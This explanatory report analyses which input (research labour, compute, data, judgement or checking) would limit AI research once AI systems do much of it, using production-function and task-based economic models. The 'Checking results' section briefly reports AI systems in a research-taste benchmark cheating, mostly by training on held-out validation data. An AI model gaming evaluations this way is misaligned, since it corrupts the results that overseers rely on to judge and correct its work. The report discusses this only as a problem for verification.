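# Bottlenecks and investment in AI research once AI can do much of the research

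## The inputs to AI research and what makes one of them a bottleneck

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It takes skilled thinking, computing power, data and time. A bottleneck is the input that limits the pace of progress, so that adding more of the others would help little. The companies that build AI have begun to hand research to AI systems, a change known as AI R&D automation. If it goes far enough, the bottleneck will shift from researchers to another input. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which input that would be and how much it would matter.

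AI already does a growing share of AI research and development. At the AI company Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%.

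### What goes into the research

Research labour is the thinking, coding and judgement behind the work, whether people or AI systems supply it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides it between two common jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, look for bugs and build datasets.

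An AI company uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Training compute produces the model the company will release. Inference compute runs existing models, for customers or for the company's own research. Mostly the same chips can do all three, so the company has to choose how to split them.

Outsiders know little about how AI companies split compute between experiments and training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. The estimate counts any training that did not directly shape a public product as an experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) starts from a press report that put OpenAI's research compute that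 year at a third of its training compute. The two figures can hardly describe the same quantity, and much of the gap may come from different ways of separating experiments from training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute used in research.

That last gap matters because inference compute turns a trained model into research labour. If running one AI researcher takes a certain amount of compute, the number a company can run is its inference compute divided by that amount. Better software lowers the amount, which is why economists multiply physical computing power by software efficiency and call the product effective compute. Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models in one test of research skill produced about half a million tokens on tasks lasting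 up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, and the paper allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and it leaves out customers' demand for the same capacity.

Data is the text, code and other material from which a model learns. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly worked around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

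Unlike the other inputs, calendar time cannot be bought directly. A training run can take three months or more, and some steps cannot begin until others have finished.

### One idea, from proposal to final run

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change to a model's internal design. So far, the idea has taken research labour and, if an AI system thought of it or wrote the code, some inference compute.

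The next step is to test the proposed change on small models, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one company does this. For each token, its model Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are called its active parameters. Before committing to that size, the company trains a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million active parameters up to 6 billion, with and without the change. It trains each model on the same amount of text per active parameter, so doubling the size doubles the text and roughly quadruples the computation. By that arithmetic, a test at 6 billion takes about 400 times as much computation as one at 300 million, and a test at the full 23 billion takes about 6,000 times as much.

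To score the change, researchers fit a curve relating training compute to prediction error in the unmodified models, then use it to estimate how much compute the old design would have needed to match the new one. A ratio of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more. Reflection AI found that differences under about 5% could not be distinguished from noise, and that models below half a billion active parameters gave little signal. The company also had to reduce the data for small models, because the final run would use some sources several times and a small model trained only on fresh text would have given a misleading forecast.

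Small tests take little compute, but they aren't enough on their own. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes another model built in this way, reports that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as the compute budget grows. A change that looks good in small tests therefore has to be tested again in larger ones. The result also depends on the measure used. In one comparison, a common alternative layout scored 1.03 against Microsoft AI's own design when measured in calculations, and 0.82 when measured in training time. It needed slightly less arithmetic but took considerably longer to train on the company's chips.

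Large tests use too much compute to run one for every idea, so Reflection AI periodically bundles many proposals and trains the next-largest model on the ladder with all of them. If the result matches the forecast, the bundle becomes the new baseline. This step also reveals changes that work alone but clash when combined. Experiment compute is the main input here, and it is divided unevenly among the runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on how to plan such ladders, works through an example with four model sizes. The best plan puts many runs at the small sizes, where they use little of the compute budget, and uses most of the budget on a few runs near the target size.

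The final run uses training compute, data and calendar time, but comparatively little new thinking. Beam's took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, or at most about 4.1 million chip-hours. The model was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, with an average of 2.3 passes over the code data. It was then trained by trial and error for another four weeks on some 10,500 chips. Most proposals never reach a final run, but each one uses experiment compute. This helps explain how experiments could take up most of a research budget.

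### Binding constraints and shadow prices

To compare the effect of adding researchers with that of adding chips, economists use elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. An input is the binding constraint on progress when the pace of progress has a substantial elasticity with respect to that input and an elasticity near zero with respect to all the others. Often no input meets this definition, because increasing any one of several inputs would help somewhat. People still tend to call the input with the largest elasticity "the bottleneck", and this looser use causes a lot of confusion.

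An input can be expensive, scarce or slow to obtain without being a bottleneck. A company may spend heavily on chips that sit idle half the week because nobody has an experiment ready, and more chips would not speed up its research. Only a handful of people may be able to write a certain kind of training example, but their rarity has no effect on progress if the model does not need the examples. Slowness misleads people most often. Suppose the negotiations for a dataset take three months, while the tests that must also finish before the final run take four. Finishing the negotiations in one month would not let the final run start any sooner.

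The shadow price of an input measures the difference. It is how much one more unit would be worth to the user, regardless of the market price.

Suppose a team thinks of 8 ideas a week and has the chips to test 12. Each tested idea is worth $50,000 to the company on average, and renting the chips for one more test costs $10,000. The team has four spare test slots, so the shadow price of a slot is zero, well below its rent, while the shadow price of an idea is $50,000. If AI assistants then raise the team's output to 80 ideas a week, it can still test only 12, so ten times as many ideas lead to only 50% more tests. Another slot is now worth $50,000, five times its rent, and another idea of average quality is worth almost nothing.

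The example is too simple in one respect. A team with 80 ideas would put some effort into picking the 12 most promising to test, and those tests would then yield more than before. Extra thought can therefore partly replace extra experiments, and the gain from abundant AI researchers depends heavily on how much of this substitution is possible.

### How far one input can replace another

Economists usually describe the trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

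Y = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is the resulting effective research effort, L is research labour and K is experiment compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour against compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so labour can replace compute at a constant rate even when there is hardly any compute left. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^a·K^(1−a). Each 1% of extra labour then adds about a% to output, whatever the mix of inputs, so more labour always helps, but each additional worker adds less. When σ is zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and the one in shorter supply alone determines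 output.

The table shows how much output differs between these cases when labour is multiplied and compute stays fixed. Each case starts with one unit each of labour, compute and output, and gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Case | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
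| Complements | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, output in this example can never pass 2, even with unlimited labour. Any σ below 1 produces such a ceiling, though it may be high. Its height depends on the weights and on how far σ is below 1.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu note that extra labour can save compute by designing better experiments, choosing better among them and making more use of small-scale tests. Sceptics reply that ideas must eventually be tested in large, expensive trials, however clever the preparation. The two ladder-building companies provide some evidence for each side, since they learn a great deal from models far smaller than the target but still train the larger models on the ladder. Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates of σ, from company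 data, support opposite conclusions.

### The law of progress

The production function gives the research effort at one moment. A second equation turns effort into progress over time. Economists took it from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and applied it to AI:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. One way to measure A is by the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. R is research effort, which is Y in the production function, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

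The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that λ is between 0 and 1. Doubling research effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because many of the new researchers work on ideas that others are already pursuing.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody can discover the same improvement twice, and Tadepalli points to easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If β = 1 and effort stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency halves its percentage growth rate. A larger β makes the slowdown steeper.

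The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the return to research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient if r = 2 and about 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

If AI systems do all the research and better software multiplies the research workforce one for one, the ratio r determines whether progress accelerates. R is then proportional to A, so the law of progress makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ exceeds β, r is above 1 and progress accelerates even with no new chips, which the literature calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. When r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls toward zero. Most published ranges for r include 1.

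The "one for one" assumption holds well for improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, since halving the compute per AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many. Reductions in training compute are a harder case because they yield more capable researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues concede that converting capability into a headcount in direct proportion is potentially questionable. Tadepalli rejects the idea that numbers can always make up for ability, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

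The one-for-one case also leaves out experiments. If the stock of chips for testing is fixed, research effort can keep rising in step with software efficiency only if labour can readily replace tests (σ above 1). If σ is below 1, effort levels off no matter how many AI researchers the company runs, and an r above 1 no longer guarantees that progress speeds up.

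## How the bottleneck moves as AI takes over research tasks

The condition on r also assumes that AI does all of the research. In 2026 AI does only some of the tasks, so the pace of progress depends on how much AI can speed up research while people still do the rest.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent coding and running experiments and 10 spent deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and running ten times faster, those 90 days shrink to 9. Deciding what to try still takes 10 days, so the project now takes 19 days, about 5.3 times faster than before.

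Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The overall speedup here is 1/(0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3. If AI made the coding and running a hundred times faster, the speedup would be 9.2. It could never pass 10, because the ten days of deciding would remain even if everything else took no time.

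A company can use the same arithmetic to work out which improvement is worth most at each stage. Before AI, halving the time spent on decisions would have cut the project from 100 days to 95, making it about 5% faster. Afterwards, it cuts the project from 19 days to 14, making it 36% faster. Deciding what to try still takes people 10 days, but that has gone from a tenth of the schedule to more than half.

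Amdahl's law takes p as given, but much of the disagreement about AI research is over whether p will keep rising. Toner and colleagues found that experts at a July 2025 workshop held several incompatible views on this. Some expected AI to write the code and run the experiments but never learn to devise whole research programmes or operate data centres, so that p stops short of 1 and progress stays manageable. Others expected p to climb towards 1, with faster research soon removing each obstacle. In another view, the list of research tasks isn't fixed, and as AI takes over the old tasks, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. People would then stay central however fast the research moves.

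### Weak links

Economists have a more flexible version of the same idea. In the task-based model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, producing anything, including new ideas, requires many tasks. Machines can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and automation reduces the number that need people. The tasks are complements, so σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, is below 1.

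Suppose AI can do half the tasks and now does ten times as much of them. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, total output rises only 1.8 times, as in the earlier table. If each unit of a task is paid for at the value of one more unit, the automated half falls from 50% of the total cost to 9%, and the human half rises to 91%. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As the output of some tasks becomes abundant, its price falls, and a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that have not improved.

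Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the unimproved tasks "weak links". They derive a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs while everything else stays the same. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Half of all paid work accounts for about a third of the economy. If AI did that half with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at the preferred σ of 0.3.

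Jones and Tonetti's evidence that σ is low comes from the whole economy. Since the 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply. Instead it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the US had kept improving its machines after 1950 but never let them take on a new task, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth in private business up to 2023.

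That figure is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool which tasks firms had automated in each decade, and they call the measurement "heroic" themselves. The estimated loss is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134%, more than all the growth that occurred, if σ is 0.5. Factories and shops also differ greatly from an AI company, where nearly all the work is already done on computers. The general point carries over better than the numbers do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

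### Why wider ability and cheaper AI cannot replace each other

Tadepalli applies the task-based model to AI research and separates two ways AI can improve. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Unlike in everyday usage, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable, because the model treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute.

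The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips that run AI researchers both stay fixed. Multiplying the chips by their efficiency gives X, the size of the AI workforce in human equivalents. The company then assigns people and AI to tasks in whatever way produces the most research. Research effort can never exceed the combined workforce, L + X. Nor can it exceed what L people could support if AI labour were free and unlimited, which is

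L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, this human ceiling is 10 times L when σ is 0, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. It is about 27 times L at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and about 370 times L at the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses. These ceilings are higher than Jones and Tonetti's formula would give because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks.

The table applies the model to a company with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5. It gives total research effort, measured in human researchers.

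| AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 100 people | 200 | 200 |
| Equal to 900 people | 360 | 1,000 |

In this example, extending a small AI workforce to more tasks achieves nothing, because it only spreads the same workers more thinly. If AI is confined to half the tasks, nine times as much AI labour raises the total from 200 to 360, and no amount would raise it past 400. Making both changes together raises the total to 1,000.

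Whether progress accelerates over time depends on how fast each kind of improvement arrives as AI technology advances. Suppose that a 1% advance in the technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The exponents λ and β again stand for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. A software-driven intelligence explosion then requires both of these:

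- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each left side by its right side gives a rate of return. Efficiency returns, λη/β, are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and they take the place of r from the case where AI did everything. Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are the number of times the human ceiling doubles. Both have to exceed 1, and the lower one eventually determines the pace. If only efficiency returns exceed 1, AI labour accumulates on the tasks it can do while people struggle with the rest. If only capability returns exceed 1, AI can do nearly everything, but its workforce grows too slowly to offset ideas getting harder to find.

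In this model, an explosion requires the share of research tasks left to people to keep shrinking fast enough, though it never has to reach zero. If the share stopped shrinking at 5%, or even 1%, an explosion would be impossible.

### What the calibration found

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research staff. Each year, the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, and the number of research staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

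Capability is harder to estimate because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

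Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

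Much therefore depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is badly measured. Tadepalli's four sources give estimates from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Assuming the same growth in staff, the lowest estimate would imply efficiency returns of about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4.

The capability result is less secure than it looks because two of its inputs are poorly known. Nobody has estimated σ between AI research tasks, so Tadepalli borrowed his value from a model of the wider economy, and his curve of task lengths is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours. Capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.9 with Jones and Tonetti's σ, and to about 1.4 with the lowest of Tadepalli's own estimates of the curve. With both changes, they fall to about 0.8 and the condition fails.

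A deeper assumption is that a task's length determines how hard it is to automate. METR's test tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and require little outside context. Deciding which line of research to abandon might take a person only an hour, yet remain hard for AI longer than a month-long coding task. If a small group of such tasks can't be automated, the human share stops shrinking, which limits further growth.

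The model's largest omission is experiment compute. Its chips only run AI researchers, so both conditions could hold while research slowed because too few experiments could be run, though how much experiments limit research is disputed. The model also leaves out training compute and any stage at which AI does all of the research. It does not cover an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement either, because an AI that chose better directions than any person would count only as an efficiency gain on that task.

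### Choosing which experiments to run

It is hard to tell in advance which research tasks will be hardest to automate. METR (2026) discussed possible bottlenecks in data, compute and the range of AI's abilities, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. One reason for the difficulty, Toner and colleagues point out, is that a bottleneck that has not appeared may not exist or may not have started to slow research yet.

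Research judgement is an obvious candidate for the next bottleneck, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it. In each run, a model proposed experiments for a research problem, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. This system was the same in every run, so a model could not do well merely by being a good programmer. Each run had at most 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each of the eight problems.

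The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. For leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

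Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and the models did not have to find the problems themselves. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that the difficulty of research lies beyond such problems. He says agents are good at improving a single measure, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product, he estimates that over 90% of the challenge is in achieving the last 1–3% of performance.

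In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) takes the opposite view. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that works through conjectures by brute force gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works, and brute-force search is well suited to finding one. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and one AI researcher he spoke to thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

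The experiment supports Patel's view for problems that come with a score, but it doesn't show how much of AI research consists of such problems. Reflection AI tests changes in bundles because some clash when combined, which is a reason to take Lambert's objection seriously.

A direct test of whether judgement is the bottleneck would give the same compute to experiments chosen by people and experiments chosen by AI. Judgement is the bottleneck if the people's choices yield clearly more progress and adding chips or AI researchers barely narrows the gap. Without such a test, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how much compute a company gives to AI-designed experiments, and whether it lays off junior engineers while hiring research scientists. These signs are weaker evidence, because habit or caution could also keep people in charge.

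### Checking results

As AI makes it easier to produce ideas and code, researchers will have more results to check. They can check a claimed speedup by running the model and timing it, but checking a claimed improvement in model design may require a very large training run, since gains in small tests often shrink at scale. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

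They show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. If a system uses half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only one of them, the improvements can at most halve the total compute. Some kinds of work also have a natural limit. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double its speed. Rapid early gains in such areas are weak evidence of how long the gains will last.

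Checkers also have to catch results obtained by cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run for cheating and confirmed each flagged case by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for validation. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the latest leading models. But this was a small set of problems with known rules, and a backlog would form if a company with thousands of agents had to examine every suspicious result by hand.

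The plainest sign that checking had become the constraint would be a queue in which finished results waited longer for a reviewer than new experiments waited for chips. More ideas would then add little, while better automatic checks would speed up the whole company. Another sign would be fast progress in making models cheaper to run but slow progress in designing them. Toner and colleagues propose recording how often people review or correct AI's work, but a fall in that number could mean either that good automatic checks had replaced the reviewers or that the company had stopped checking.

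### Data and feedback from the physical world

Some information has to come from outside the computer. AI companies can record their own researchers at work, so they have plenty of examples from which AI could learn AI research, but they have far fewer from hospitals, factories or chemistry laboratories. Toner and colleagues call what is missing "last-mile" data. They think a company could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful in other fields.

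Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating narrow AI abilities, which help find better algorithms and so feed back into research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy but don't necessarily feed back. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while AI's usefulness in most jobs grew slowly. Data would then limit what the research could be used for, but would not slow the research.

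Data could also limit the research directly, if models can no longer improve without more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found grounds for optimism, because most past improvements in algorithms had let models learn more from the same data. There is less room for such gains in research outside the computer. In many fields even the best experts have to try something, see what happens and then try something else, and adding researchers does not shorten the wait for results. Simulations and automated laboratories may help, though nobody yet knows in how many fields.

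The clearest evidence that data had become the bottleneck would be a new dataset improving the next model much more than the same amount spent on chips. A large data budget alone would be weak evidence. Another sign would be a widening gap between fast progress in coding and mathematics, where models can generate their own training data, and slow progress in areas where they need outside examples. If models learned new tasks from fewer and fewer examples as AI took over more of the research, that would be evidence against a data bottleneck.

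### Dividing one stock of chips

Every chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore concludes that a company should run no AI researchers if experiment compute is the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

If a company's people already propose enough good experiments to keep every chip busy, moving 10% of the chips to AI researchers means 10% fewer experiments, so the rest must each yield 11% more to break even. Moving half the chips means the rest must each yield twice as much. If the AI only adds ideas like those already waiting, and nobody can tell which are the most promising, the yield doesn't rise and the chips moved to the AI are wasted.

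The answer changes if those conditions don't hold. A company with idle chips should run AI researchers even if their ideas are mediocre. Average ideas also help if someone can pick out the best ones. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that spent 38% of its tokens on reflection and planning, and the rest on coding agents. The system got comparable or better results from fewer attempts, so planning and reflection replaced some experiments at that scale.

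Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. In a production function for research, that implies an elasticity of about 0.7 for compute. If doubling both compute and labour doubles output, the elasticity for labour is about 0.3.

Suppose that a company's research chips, if all used to run AI researchers as good as human ones, could run n of them per staff member. Moving the first 1% of chips from experiments to AI researchers lowers output by 0.7%. It also adds n% to research labour, which raises output by about 0.3n%. The move therefore increases output if n is above 2.3. Running no AI researchers is best only if they need an extreme amount of compute, or if extra labour cannot make up for lost experiments at all. If a leading company could run millions of AI researchers, as estimated,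 n would be in the thousands.

How many more AI researchers to run depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. σ again measures how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. The table shows the best share of research chips to give to AI researchers, for a company that starts with people and experiments in balance.

| Substitution between labour and experiments | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
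|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 29% | 30% |
| σ = 0.5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| σ = 0 | 0% | 0% |

With σ at 0.5, if each AI researcher needs a hundredth as many chips to run, the share of chips the company should use for AI researchers falls from 5% to 0.6%. That smaller share still runs about 64 AI researchers for each human researcher, up from 5, but most of the chips saved should go to experiments. At any value of σ, the company should stop adding AI researchers when giving up another 1% of its experiments would raise the yield of the rest by less than 1%.

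A company's actual split could therefore help reveal σ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how much compute goes to training, experiments, internal use of AI and customers, and rates this as fairly feasible because they probably already record most of it. The paper treats a shift towards internal use as a possible sign of automation. If AI researchers became much cheaper and their share of research chips stayed about the same, that would suggest labour replaces experiments fairly easily, while a sharp fall in the share would suggest it does not. The comparison would need a period when AI became cheaper without learning to do many new tasks, because new tasks would raise the share whatever the value of σ.

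## Whether limited compute caps the gain from abundant AI researchers

How easily labour can replace experiments affects more than the division of chips. It also determines how much a company would gain from a nearly unlimited supply of AI researchers. Sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion argue that the gain would soon run out for lack of compute. Their argument goes like this:

1. Research needs experiments, because theory alone rarely reveals which ideas will improve a model.
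2. Experiments need compute.
3. Past a certain point, extra thought cannot make up for missing experiments.
4. The stock of chips grows slowly compared with the supply of AI researchers.
5. So abundant AI researchers soon run out of compute for experiments, and adding more of them barely speeds up research.

Few people dispute that AI research needs experiments and compute to run them. The stock of chips grows perhaps two- or threefold a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether more thinking by AI researchers can replace experiments.

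### How low the cap could be

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies the compute bottleneck objection before concluding that it is unconvincing. It gives labour and compute equal weights in the production function, holds compute fixed and lets labour grow. The cap then depends on ρ, the exponent that determines σ.

With ρ at −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a hundred times makes it 6 times as fast, and a thousand times makes it 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero, and the speedup approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 32 times. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

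| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |

Small differences in σ have little effect on the gain from early increases in labour but a large effect on the cap. When σ rises from 0.71 to 0.91, the gain from a tenfold increase in labour rises from a factor of 2.4 to 3.0, while the cap rises from 6 to about 1,000. The cap also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, raising that weight from a half to two thirds lowers the cap from 32 to under 8.

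A cap of 32 times on the speedup would still let a company do a year's research in eleven days. Sceptics add that the company could not sustain this pace, because ideas get harder to find. Each improvement would take more experiments than the last, so with a fixed stock of chips the pace would start to fall.

### Estimates borrowed from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, took their value of ρ from a 2014 estimate for US manufacturing in which σ was 0.7, which gives a cap of about 6. Forethought reports that estimates from across the economy imply caps from about 2 to about 100.

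There are good reasons not to trust these figures for AI research. Economists usually observe firms whose ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the objection works only if the formula still holds when labour grows a thousandfold. Their estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

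Studies over longer periods also tend to find higher values of σ. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks, though they would have to test them on the same scarce chips. It also points out that AI can improve by several routes, such as better data or better software around a finished model. If even one of these needs few large experiments, research can shift towards it.

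Forethought's own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, comes mainly from a judgement about how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress. Forethought finds a cap below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, because such researchers could remove bugs, stop failing experiments early and design better ones. The range therefore rests largely on intuition, and a sceptic with a different intuition about the cap has no reason to accept it. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

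### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. If so, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

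Much of the data is guesswork. Headcounts came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for how many calculations a dollar would buy. They had estimates of training compute for published models but none of research compute, so they assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio in the press report on OpenAI in 2024.

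They then estimated σ in two ways. In the total-compute version, all research compute counts equally. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell, as expected if companies were replacing labour with compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

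In the frontier-experiment version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. That number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by an allowance for what companies can learn from smaller tests. Individual calculations became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive. Companies paid for these experiments anyway instead of relying more on staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-scale experiments.

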